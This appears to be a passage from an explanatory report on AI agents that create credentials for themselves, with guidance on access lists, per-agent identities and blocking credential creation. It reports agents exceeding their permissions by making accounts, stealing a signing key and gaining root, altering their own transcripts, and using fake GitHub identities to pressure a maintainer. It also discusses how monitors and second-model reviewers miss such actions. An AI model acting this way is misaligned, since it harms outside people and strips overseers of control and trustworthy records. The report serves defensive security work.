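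Much of the evidence about OpenAI's own servers comes from OpenAI, though the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently examined the agents' behaviour, but mostly from 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the June accounts and the events of 19 July, and METR did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. METR also found that agents had made small changes to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an agent's own record cannot be the only evidence of what it did.

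OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but people did receive the alert of 27 June, and they let the run go on. A new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If this rule had been applied to the port sweep in June, it would probably have stopped the run about a day after the agents created their accounts, and a week before the outage.

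### Root access without a new credential

The agent that changed a post's timestamp, described earlier, gave itself root access by editing a file. It added rights to an existing identity rather than creating a new account, key or token, so a search for new credentials would have missed the change.

The setting probably limited the harm. OpenAI designed its research environment to give each run its own container, so the edited file is deleted if OpenAI discards the container afterwards. On a permanent server, the same edit would give the agent's account root access until someone noticed the change. If the ticket agent made that edit on such a server to restart a stuck program, the company using it could delete every API key the agent had made and still leave it in full control of the machine.

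OpenAI found this episode when it reviewed the agents' reasoning during its investigation. The review also showed that in one of the training runs that produced the model behind most of the July attack, agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as the run went on. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will keep to the same limits after a change of model, even if its tasks and permissions stay the same.

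### Fake accounts on a public service

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what new models can do, had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise.

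In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but a maintainer spotted the problem and refused. The agent used Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The agent did not need permission to issue credentials in any of AISI's systems, because anyone can open an account on a public service such as GitHub. An agent with internet access can therefore create working identities that never appear in its operator's directory. AISI could not have found these accounts by reviewing its own systems, and it had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

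Some of the accounts also outlasted the run in which the agent created them. The agent left instructions for reusing accounts and other things it had made, and later agents found and used them. The same thing had happened at OpenAI no more than nine days earlier, with a different company's models and a different kind of credential. In both places, ending one agent's run did not end the access it had gained, because other agents were working on similar tasks and could reach what it had left.

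The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI discovered it on the 28th, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of a research system. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, which compares well with OpenAI's response. But the alert was about network traffic, as OpenAI's first alert had been, and neither organisation reports an alert triggered by the creation of an account.

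Some of the tasks were set up incorrectly, so the agent believed it could solve them only by going beyond what AISI intended. Similarly, at OpenAI, agents with impossible tasks did most of the searching for other routes. But setup errors don't fully explain the behavior, because agents in some of AISI's runs went beyond what was intended even though they had the instructions they needed.

The institute's researchers later ran Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

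Before giving the ticket agent access, an operator might ask it whether it may create an API key. A correct answer is weak evidence that the agent won't create one when a ticket gets stuck. Withholding the permission to create keys is much better protection.

Some agents misuse a credential without creating another. In April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS used a token it had found but created no new access. The agent that got into WorkOS's sales tool in October apparently created none either. Such an agent can do serious damage while inside, but the operator can shut it out by revoking the credential it found. At OpenAI and AISI, investigators also had to look for everything the agents had made.

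### How often agents do this

AISI's runs give a rough idea of how much models differ. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). AISI identified no such actions in the 44 runs with the other five models.

These percentages cover every kind of unsanctioned action, so the rate for creating accounts must be the same or lower. Most of the actions also came from one agent's long effort to get its code accepted. The clean record of the other five models is limited evidence that they behave well. If they had equal shares of the 44 runs, each had about nine, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would still have about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

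The rate at which agents created credentials in OpenAI's incident is unknown, because the company counts the accounts but not the agents that made them. METR reports that the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. With so many runs, even rare behaviour can cause a major incident, especially if one agent's success helps the others.

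The same arithmetic applies to a company with a single support desk. Suppose the ticket agent creates an unauthorised key in one session out of 10,000, a figure invented for this example. At 500 sessions a day, the company would get a new key about every 20 days. If the keys never expired and nobody removed them, it would have about 18 after a year. A test of a few hundred sessions before launch would probably not have produced any.

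The most serious cases all come from tests in which the operator had reduced the safeguards, so their rates are probably higher than those in ordinary products. The best evidence for this is the finding, described earlier, that OpenAI's production software and instructions could make break-ins more than a hundred times rarer. OpenAI calls the experiments behind it preliminary and doesn't publish the original rate, so nobody can calculate how often break-ins would still happen. The experiments may also be little help in predicting how often an agent would add a key with its own service account, because that involves no break-in.

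AISI wrote in August that there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", but cautioned that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other conditions. This is mildly reassuring, but only if someone was in a position to notice such activity. OpenAI found the June accounts because a server failed, and the timestamp episode because its staff reread old training runs after an attack. Few companies would reread a support agent's transcripts if its work appeared to be going well.

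## Giving each agent its own identity and listing what it may hold

Suppose an administrator at the company with the ticket agent finds an API key for the orders database that she doesn't recognise. It is seven weeks old, and the log shows only that the support team's service account created it. An engineer may have needed it for a report, or the agent may have made it to finish a ticket. If the company kept no record of what it had authorised, she has to ask around. She can't safely delete the key until she gets an answer, because the support desk may depend on it.

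An access list is the operator's record of each agent, its owner, its task and every credential it may hold. An administrator who finds a credential in a system can quickly check it against the list. If it isn't listed, she can treat it as unauthorised and disable it while she looks for an explanation. The list helps the operator detect keys that an agent has made for itself, but it doesn't stop the agent from making them.

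### Building the list

The operator first has to find its agents. It can start with the cloud directory, but teams also build agents on platforms such as Salesforce and Databricks, and Microsoft (2026) notes that each platform may keep its own record. Bills from model providers are worth checking too, because an agent on a developer's laptop may not appear in any directory.

Each agent then needs an identity that nothing else uses, a named person as its owner, a narrow task and an end date. The owner should know what the agent is for and be able to decide that the company no longer needs it. A stranger should be able to judge whether an action belongs to the task, so "customer support" is too broad. The end date forces somebody to decide whether to keep the agent, which nobody seems to have done for the old test app at Microsoft.

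Deciding what the agent may hold is harder. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an operator can grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, but they don't answer the question. A workable approach is to start with the access that last month's tickets required and add more when a ticket fails, although this will probably frustrate support staff for a few weeks.

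The entry for the ticket agent might look like this, with invented names and dates:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Ticket agent, live support desk |
| Identity | agent-tickets-01, used by no other agent or person |
| Owner | Dana Whitlock, support manager (deputy: Omar Reyes) |
| Task | Answer and close tickets about missing orders |
| End date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |
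| Acts for | Itself when reading data; Whitlock when making a refund |
| May create credentials or grant access | No, in any system |
| Approved | 7 December 2026, by the head of IT |

The second half of the entry covers the credentials:

| Credential | Scope | Expiry | Issuer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate for the agent's own identity | Proves its identity | 24 hours, with automatic renewal until the end date | Company certificate authority |
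| Access token for the orders database | Read orders | 1 hour, no refresh token | Company authorization server |
| Access and refresh tokens for the ticket system | Read, answer and close tickets about missing orders | 1 hour for the access token; 31 March 2027 for the refresh token | Ticket system, after Whitlock's consent |
| Token for the payments service | Refund one order | 10 minutes, no refresh token | Company authorization server, after Whitlock approves the refund |
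| API key ending in 7Q4F for the courier's tracking service | Read parcel status | 31 March 2027 | Courier |

From this entry, the administrator can see that the agent should never have an API key for the orders database. She can also see that the refresh token and the courier's key would do the most harm if somebody copied them, because both last for months, while everything else expires within a day unless renewed.

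The list identifies each key by its last few characters and leaves out the secret itself. If it contained every agent's working credentials, an intruder who found it could use them all, and so could an agent that came across it while searching documents.

### Whose name appears in the log

Letting the ticket agent sign in as the support manager is the quickest setup and takes almost no effort to run, but the log then shows her name beside both her work and the agent's. If the agent makes an API key at 11:40, the log shows that she made it, and an investigator can tell her actions from the agent's only by comparing the log's times with the agent's transcript. Sharing her login also has the drawbacks described earlier, such as giving the agent all her permissions.

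A service account separates the agent's actions from hers but can still leave a poor record. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose developers, short of time, reuse an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceeded the agent's authority and changes to suppliers' bank details. The investigators have only chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which is enough by itself to show clearly what happened.

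This problem gets worse when several agents share the account. If one needs to read orders and another needs to issue refunds, the account must allow both, so each agent can do the other's job. If one of them makes a key, the log doesn't show which one. OpenAI's package server had this problem with its shared credential. A shared account is easy to maintain because it has one set of permissions and one key to replace, but the operator can't revoke that key without stopping every agent that uses it. That gives the operator a strong reason to hesitate during an incident, when delay does the most harm.

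If each agent had its own identity, the administrator could see from the log entry for the seven-week-old key that the ticket agent created it. The administrator could then disable that agent and leave the others running. However, the operator would have more identities to create, more permissions to set and more owners to follow up with.

An operator can go further and give every run its own identity, which would show which ticket led to the key. At 500 sessions a day, the support desk would use 182,500 identities a year, so this makes sense only if software creates and deletes them. For most operators, one identity per agent and a run number in each log entry should be enough. The system that starts the run should attach the number, because an agent could leave out or change a number it supplied itself.

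Separate identities would have helped OpenAI work out which runs were leaving messages on its server. They would have helped less after 13 July, when agents stole the signing key and could forge tokens for any identity.

### Tokens that identify both the user and the agent

Some actions need a person's authority. When the ticket agent refunds a lost order, the company will want a record that Whitlock approved the refund and that the agent carried it out. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) provides a way to put both identities in one token.

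The agent sends the authorization server one token that represents Whitlock and another that proves its own identity. The server checks both, decides whether this agent may act for her, and issues a new token for the payments service. The central part of that token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "dana.whitlock",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-tickets-01" },
  "scope": "refund"
}
```

The first line identifies the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using, and the second identifies the actor, which is the agent. If the payments service records both, an auditor can distinguish this refund from one Whitlock made herself.

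The standard also allows impersonation, in which a server issues a token containing only the user's identity. The payments service then can't distinguish the agent from Whitlock, and its log shows the agent's actions as hers, just as if the agent had used her login. Operators should check which kind of token their server issues, since the same exchange can produce either.

Longer delegation chains are harder to control. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several people within one task and hand parts of it to other agents. The standard can nest each earlier actor's record inside the next, but it calls for the receiving service to base its decision only on the subject and the latest actor. The earlier names help an investigator afterwards but don't restrict access at the time.

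A delegated token shows that the agent had Whitlock's authority, but it can't prove that she wanted a particular refund. So the company still needs to give the token a narrow scope and keep a record of what she approved.

An operator can choose an arrangement for each tool separately. In the example in Stevens's *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (2026), the agent runs one query with a token that represents the employee and uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A separate backend program sends email after someone approves it. The email arrangement is the safest of the three because the agent never holds an email credential that it could keep.

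### What Microsoft and Google provide

Microsoft's product for this is Entra Agent ID, which became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). It gives each agent an agent identity, which Microsoft describes as a special service principal without credentials of its own. Every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. The blueprint holds the credentials, and the software that runs the agents uses them to obtain tokens. When an agent acts for a user, the token has the user as its subject and the agent identity as its actor.

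This design could mislead someone filling in an access list. The ticket agent's own entry would show no stored secret, yet anyone with a secret from its blueprint could sign in as that agent or any other agent made from it. Each blueprint therefore needs its own entry listing its secrets and certificates. Bertram (2026) warns in *Entra Agent IDs* that a second secret on a blueprint is usually left over from a migration.

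Agents can also inherit permissions from their blueprint. If an administrator grants the blueprint an inheritable permission, Microsoft automatically gives it to all the blueprint's agents. In an emergency, disabling the blueprint stops all its agents from signing in.

Microsoft requires each new agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for its purpose and for deciding whether to keep it. The sponsor corresponds to the owner on the access list, though Microsoft uses "owner" for an optional technical role. If someone creates an agent through an app and doesn't choose a sponsor, Microsoft makes the creator the sponsor by default, so a name in the field doesn't prove that anyone agreed to take responsibility. Microsoft also offers a workflow that transfers agents to someone else when their sponsor changes jobs. The security company Semperis warns that audits and incident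 responders are more likely to miss agents with neither an owner nor a sponsor. There should be no such agents, and Entra's overview page shows how many exist.

Microsoft says Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. If the ticket agent added a key, the log would show the agent as an ordinary service principal, and the administrator would have to look up its object ID, a unique identifier, to learn that it was an agent. She can save that step by putting the object ID in the access list. Sign-in logs are easier to use because they have a filter for agents.

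Giving every run its own identity may not be practical in Entra. Microsoft limits outside platforms that work without a signed-in user to 250 agent identities per blueprint, and our support desk would need that many in half a day. Bertram describes the limit as applying to all the identities a blueprint can ever create. If so, deleting old ones wouldn't help.

Conditional Access, the Entra feature that allows or blocks sign-ins according to rules, has another limit. A rule aimed at an agent identity doesn't cover requests the agent makes on a user's behalf, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Such a rule could stop the ticket agent from reading orders under its own identity but leave it able to make refunds on Whitlock's behalf. Agent identities work in any Entra directory, but Conditional Access for agents needs a more expensive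 licence.

Google Cloud comes closer to preventing lasting keys. Agents don't share identities by default, and developers can't generate long-lived service account keys for them, so the ticket agent couldn't make one for its own identity. Google ties each access token to the agent's certificate, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. When an agent acts for a user, Google's logs record both the user's identity and the agent's.

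The certificate is valid for 24 hours, but Google renews it automatically, so the agent will keep its access past its end date unless somebody removes it. Google also has a central store for the API keys that agents need for outside services. The courier's key would go there, which would protect it from casual copying. The courier still decides how long the key works, so the operator has to record when it expires and replace it on time.

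### Standards are still at an early stage

NIST says agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. Microsoft and Google have built products on much the same principle. There is less agreement on the details. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, and whether it should be fixed or change with each task.

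The project would build on existing standards. OAuth would control what agents may do, and SPIFFE, which Google already uses, could identify the running software. SCIM could create and remove an agent's identities across many systems at once, which would make the access list much easier to keep current. The project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

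*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of them and is still collecting comments, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI). The centre plans to produce a practical guide with worked examples, but operators shouldn't wait for it before they start listing what each agent may hold.

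The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, has been working on the same problem. In October 2025, one of its groups published a white paper on AI and identity, calling for further work. In a later submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between the detailed control people expect from access systems and what organisations have put in place. Current products have a similar gap. An operator can buy a product that issues tokens identifying both the user and the agent, then find that its access rules consider only the user.

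### Agents and keys that never reach the list

An access list built from requests misses keys that agents create for themselves and agents that employees build without filing a request. In Entra, any user can create a blueprint if the directory's settings allow it.

Vendors have started to register agents automatically. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that every new agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, now gets an Entra identity, and customers can't opt out. Microsoft's Agent 365 also imports agents from other companies' platforms into one registry. Organisations registered more than 50 million agents there between its launch in May 2026 and mid-November. Nobody could list that many by hand, but the figure doesn't measure how many agents are missing from the registry.

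The operator therefore has to rebuild the list from the systems themselves. For the ticket agent, this means exporting the orders database's users and keys, the directory's service principals and blueprints with their secrets, the apps connected to the ticket system, and the keys in the courier's account. Someone then compares the export with the approved entry. Any credential found only in the export needs an explanation. If a credential is only in the approved entry, the entry is probably out of date, though the export may have missed a system. Credentials in both still need their scope and expiry checked, because an agent with the right permission can widen an old grant without creating anything new.

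If the operator copies everything it finds into the list, the agent's unauthorised key becomes an approved one and the comparison no longer catches it. A person must be able to say that they asked for each addition and give a reason other than that the agent needed it.

Such a comparison would probably have exposed the June accounts at OpenAI and the guest user at Salesloft, but not the forged tokens or the fake GitHub accounts. It would also have caught the edited file that gave an agent root access, but only if the export included each machine's administrator settings, which operators can add fairly easily.

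## Withholding the power to issue credentials

The ticket agent's entry on the access list rules out creating credentials or granting access, but the orders database doesn't enforce that. If the agent's account still has permission to add API keys, the database will create a key whenever the agent requests one. The operator has to remove the permission in the database itself.

Nearly every agent should be allowed to use credentials but not to create them or grant access to anyone, including itself. The ticket agent can still get a new token every hour, because the authorization server issues the token and fixes its scope and lifetime. The agent would have issuing power if it could choose who gets access, what the access covers or how long it lasts.

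This control works before a lasting credential exists. It would have stopped Midnight Blizzard from granting access through Microsoft's old test app, but it would not have prevented the June accounts at OpenAI, which began with a software flaw, or the fake accounts on GitHub. It hardly affects the work of a support agent, which has no reason to make keys, but it interferes considerably more with the work of an agent that sets up servers.

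### Permissions that amount to issuing power

Each provider has its own names for the power to issue credentials, and many of them don't mention credentials. The table lists the main names for Microsoft's directory (which programs manage through an interface called Microsoft Graph), AWS (Amazon's cloud platform), Google Cloud, GitHub and Kubernetes (a common system for running programs on clusters of machines).

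| System | Permission | What its holder could make or gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Graph | `Application.ReadWrite.All` | A secret for any of the organisation's apps, and so that app's access |
| Microsoft Graph | `Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy` | New apps, and secrets for any app it owns |
| Microsoft Graph | `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` | More permissions for any app, including itself |
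| Microsoft Graph | `User.Create` | New user accounts |
| Microsoft Graph | `Policy.ReadWrite.PermissionGrant` | Looser rules on which apps users may approve |
| Microsoft Entra | Ownership of an app registration | A secret for that app |
| AWS | `iam:CreateAccessKey` | A lasting key for an existing user |
| AWS | `iam:CreateUser` with `iam:CreateLoginProfile` | A new user with a password |
| AWS | `iam:AttachUserPolicy` or `iam:PutUserPolicy` | More permissions for a user |
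| AWS | `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` | Permission for another identity to take on a role |
| AWS | `iam:PassRole` with permission to start a server | A server that runs with another role's permissions |
| AWS | `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` | A copy of a stored secret |
| Google Cloud | `iam.serviceAccountKeys.create` | A service account key, which by default never expires |
| Google Cloud | `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken` | Tokens for another service account |
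| Google Cloud | `resourcemanager.projects.setIamPolicy` | A role on the project for any identity |
| GitHub | Repository administration (write) | Deploy keys and new collaborators |
| GitHub | Workflows (write) | A changed build script that can use the pipeline's secrets |
| Kubernetes | `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | A token for a service account |
| Kubernetes | `create` on `rolebindings`, with `bind` | A role for any identity |
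| Kubernetes | `get` or `list` on `secrets` | Copies of stored credentials |
| Kubernetes | `create` on `pods` | A program that runs under another service account |

The holder of `Application.ReadWrite.All` can add a secret to an app that already reads everyone's mail and then sign in as that app, much as the SolarWinds intruders did. Microsoft cautions that such permissions let an app "act as other entities". The risk is easy to miss because Microsoft also states that the permission doesn't allow an app to manage consent grants, which sounds as though the holder can't widen anyone's access.

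An agent with the `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` permission can grant itself more permissions. It would bypass the consent screen that a person sees because, as Microsoft warns, permissions granted through the API take effect immediately and without review.

Microsoft has been adding narrower permissions. One of them, `AppRegistration.Create`, lets an app register new apps but not change existing ones. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) reports that it was in Microsoft's documentation in August but not yet in the author's own directory. Another, `User.Create`, is already available and replaces a much broader permission to edit every user. Both are improvements for a program that has to create apps or users, but the ticket agent should have neither, since one new account is enough to give it lasting access.

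Several items in the table give access indirectly. An agent that can read a store of secrets doesn't need to create a key, because it can copy one that works until somebody replaces it. Agents at OpenAI did this in July. A build pipeline, which turns code into running software, usually holds credentials for the systems it updates. An agent that can edit the pipeline's scripts can use those credentials even if its own account can't open the systems. Ownership of an app registration is the easiest to overlook, because it doesn't appear among an agent's permissions and an operator has to look it up app by app.

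### Blocks that cover over-privileged agents

Removing permissions from each agent separately works only if nobody makes a mistake, such as adding the ticket agent to an administrators' group. Cloud providers therefore offer organisation-wide blocks that apply even when an identity has too many permissions.

In AWS, an account is a container for a team's servers and data, and a large company may have hundreds. A service control policy limits what anyone in those accounts can do. If the policy denies `iam:CreateAccessKey`, the ticket agent can't make a key even after the account's administrator gives it full administrator rights, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*. The policy doesn't apply to the management account, from which the company runs all the others, so no agent should work there. It also doesn't restrict the special roles that AWS's own services use.

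AWS supplies a ready-made policy that denies new access keys to each account's root user, the login with unrestricted rights. The policy is off by default, according to AWS's *Strongly recommended controls with preventive behavior*. One version accepts a list of exempt identities, and an operator could adapt it to cover every agent's role. Another example policy, on AWS's security blog, stops employees from creating individual users. Forbidding accounts from leaving the organisation is also sensible, since the policies would no longer cover accounts that left. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes such a ban in a new setup that AWS has released to a limited number of customers.

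AWS strongly recommends trying these policies on a few accounts first, because a careless denial can lock staff out of services they need.

Google Cloud applies one of these blocks by default. It says organisations created since 3 May 2024 can't create service account keys unless an administrator turns the block off. Older organisations may still allow them. The default also stops people from uploading public keys. Otherwise, an agent could generate a key pair, upload the public key and sign in with the private one. Another default prevents an agent from sharing a project with an identity outside the company.

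Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* explains that the constraints on service accounts aren't retroactive, so existing keys, such as one left over from a migration, would keep working. Anyone with the organisation policy administrator role can also remove a block with a single command, so an agent with that role would effectively have the power to issue credentials. Google lets customers forbid new service accounts altogether, but this is more disruptive because some Google services create an account for themselves when a customer first turns them on, and fail if account creation is blocked.

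Entra's equivalent is a set of policies on app credentials. Microsoft says an administrator can block new passwords, which it also calls secrets, on every app and service principal. That setting doesn't block certificates, which apps can also use to sign in, and the intruders at Malwarebytes used one. A separate restriction rejects any new certificate unless it comes from an authority the operator trusts. Administrators can set it only through the programming interface, so those who use only the settings screen won't see it.

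The setting that blocks "custom passwords" also has a misleading name. It stops people and programs from choosing an app's secret themselves, but Microsoft notes that Entra will still generate one on request. Existing secrets keep working under all these blocks, and a policy written for one app overrides the organisation-wide policy, as Practical 365's *Management Policies for Apps and Service Principals at Tenant and App Level* points out. The operator must therefore ensure that no agent can edit the policies.

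### Limits on consent

An agent that works in a browser under an employee's login can click a consent button as easily as the employee can. Under Microsoft's current default for new directories, users can't approve apps that request access to mail, calendars, chats or broad sets of files, according to Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*. Microsoft extended this restriction to contacts and tasks between June and July 2026. Apps that users had already approved kept their access, according to a Microsoft notice that itelio republished.

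Users can still approve apps that request less access, so the default would probably not have prevented Midnight Blizzard's consent step. To prevent that, an operator has to turn off user consent and have administrators decide on each request. Microsoft notes that developers can still manage permissions for their own apps. Employees will wait longer for new tools, which may be the main drawback.

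In Entra, a user can come under several consent policies and needs only one that permits the request. A strict policy written only for the agents' accounts therefore has no effect while the general policy is looser. The operator has to tighten the general policy and then give selected employees more freedom.

### Permission boundaries

AWS also lets an administrator set a permissions boundary on a single user or role. The boundary grants nothing by itself. An action goes through only if both the agent's own permissions and the boundary allow it:

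effective permissions = granted permissions ∩ boundary

Suppose the boundary allows only reading from file storage, and an engineer later gives the agent permission to create users. The agent's attempt to create one will fail. If the company also has a service control policy, that policy has to allow the action too.

Operators should be careful about copying example policies written for people. The sample boundary for ordinary staff in AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* lets each employee manage their own access keys. The same boundary would not stop an agent from creating a key for itself, so an agent's boundary should omit that permission.

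A boundary also has to deny access to stored secrets explicitly, because leaving them out doesn't always block access. A secret can have its own policy that names the users who may read it, and in AWS's example an employee reads such a secret even though his boundary doesn't mention secrets.

### When administration is the agent's job

Some agents can't do their work under the basic rule. For example, the company might have another agent that deploys its software. To launch a new service for handling returns, that agent would have to create an identity for the service and let it read the orders database.

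The operator could let this agent issue credentials within a boundary. In an AWS example, a fictional employee named Zhang may create users only if he attaches a particular boundary to each one, and AWS refuses the request if he forgets. But Zhang can also create access keys for every existing user except the administrator, and he can create a user who can read files that he can't. AWS accepts that the administrator is in effect trusting Zhang with those files. An operator shouldn't trust an agent that far just to save some setup work.

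It is safer to have a separate service issue credentials on request. The deployment agent asks for an identity that can read orders, and the issuing service checks the request against rules that the agent can't edit. If the request passes, the service creates the identity and delivers the credential directly to the returns service. The agent never sees the credential, so it can't keep a copy.

Cloud platforms already have most of the features needed to withhold the power to issue credentials. AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* describes a setup in which developers can create roles only through CloudFormation, AWS's deployment service. Role names must begin with "app/", and a boundary prevents developers from using the roles to gain more rights. In Entra, an operator can block everyone except the issuing service from creating new app secrets.

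If the agent needs broad rights only during setup, the operator can grant them temporarily. AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes a vendor that receives temporary permission to build its servers and create one role for later operations. The role remains after the setup permissions expire, so the example includes a permissions boundary on it.

An issuing service handles requests in seconds, and it would have caught any grant outside its rules. But it is probably the most expensive option to build, and a flaw in it could be disastrous. The part of OpenAI's package server that renewed tokens was in effect an issuing service, and in June it accepted a forged administrator token from an agent and returned a valid one. Operators should protect an issuing service at least as well as the signing key it uses.

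### Human approval and "always allow"

A person can ask questions that an issuing service's rules may not cover, such as whether the returns service needs customers' addresses, or whether anyone wanted a returns service in the first place. So human approval suits rare or unusual grants. Approval may take minutes, or days over a weekend.

Approval becomes less useful as requests pile up, because people who see the same prompt all day tend to stop reading it. This problem, known as approval fatigue, is clearest with coding agents. The software around a coding agent lets it act freely within a sandbox (a restricted working area) and asks the user to approve anything else. To reduce interruptions, products such as Claude Code and Codex let users save a rule that allows similar commands in future.

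Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, describe the effect with sets. If S is what the sandbox allows and each saved rule π allows the actions ⟦π⟧, then the agent can do the following without asking:

A(P) = S ∪ ⋃ ⟦π⟧, for every rule π in the saved set P

Each new rule can only enlarge the set of permitted actions, and the software checks whether an action is in that set, not why the agent wants to take it. The paper cites an Anthropic figure that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had saved at least one rule for shell commands by June 2026. Yang and colleagues found that agents can propose reusable rules that allow far more than the task needs, though their experiments assumed the user would approve them.

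A saved rule that lets an agent create keys gives it standing power to issue credentials. Operators should turn off "always allow" for anything in the table above and require a new decision each time. They can limit approval fatigue by asking people about fewer actions. If the deployment agent runs 300 commands a day and two of them grant access (invented figures), the approver should see only those two. The request should state who will get access, to what and until when. It should go to the owner of the orders database, because an engineer waiting for the deployment to finish has too much reason to say yes. If nobody answers, the system should deny the request.

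### Review by a second model

A second model can review every request within seconds, without fatigue. OpenAI offers this in its coding product, Codex, as "auto-review". When the agent attempts a tool call that needs elevated permissions, another model examines the call first and either blocks it or asks the user.

After the July incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments with auto-review on a set of the agents' recorded runs. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, which is encouraging, especially since the actions included real attacks by highly capable models.

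The result doesn't show that auto-review would have prevented the incident, because the agents had no reviewer at the time and nobody knows what they would have done after a refusal. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested. It also doesn't report how often the reviewer flags harmless actions, which matters because an operator may well turn off a reviewer that raises constant false alarms. Flagging most dangerous actions still leaves some unflagged, and one missed grant can be enough to give an agent lasting access.

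The response to a flag therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt to create a key. An agent that can keep trying has about a 65% chance of getting at least one key in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the first flag ends the run, the agent gets a key only if its first attempt gets through, which is a 10% chance. These figures are illustrative, but the difference matters in practice when agents are persistent.

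The experiment also provides little evidence about the ticket agent. Breaking into another company looks dangerous in almost any transcript, while an agent adding a key with its own service account looks like ordinary administration. The call that adds the key may not reach the reviewer if the account already has the permission, because auto-review covers calls that need elevated permissions.

For the deployment agent, an issuing service should handle routine grants and a person should decide the exceptions. A second model is worth adding to either, but it shouldn't be the only check on whether an agent gets a new credential.

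### A mandatory access control framework

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that applies mandatory access control to an AI agent's tools. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that users and programs can't override.

Before the agent starts, the operator labels each tool by whether it reads, writes or executes something, how sensitive that action is, and whether the tool's output is trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has gone, such as from a web search to the agent and on to an email tool. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules, starting with the most specific. The first rule that matches determines whether SEAgent allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

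One of the rules denies a sensitive change if the agent has already read unverified text from outside. If a customer hid an instruction to create an API key in a ticket, this rule would stop the ticket agent from following it. Every refund begins with a customer's ticket, so the rule would probably also block legitimate refunds unless the support desk made an exception for them.

SEAgent did well against the attacks it was built for. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks that use outside text to hijack an agent, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On a set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both after the agent had read Wikipedia. With SEAgent's memory component turned on, 68% of tool calls were correct, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent.

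The evidence is thinner for groups of agents. In one worked scenario, SEAgent stops an untrusted agent from getting a trusted one to unlock a door. A larger test with several agents measured speed and task success but did not enforce the rules.

A bigger problem for self-granted access is that the researchers assume agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI contradict this, because no attacker was directing the agents. The researchers' definition of escalation is broad enough to include self-granted access, since it covers any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires.

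The assumption affects what SEAgent would catch, because its rules mostly check for untrustworthy sources. Suppose the ticket agent's token expires when it has read only the staff handbook and the orders database, both labelled as trusted, and it decides to make a key to finish its task. No rule matches, so SEAgent allows the call.

An operator could fix this with a rule that denies key-creating tools to every agent, whatever it has read. SEAgent's rule language already supports rules about specific tools. The operator would also have to remove the "always allow this pattern" option that SEAgent offers users when it asks about an action, because choosing it would create a permanent exception to a rule that users aren't supposed to override.

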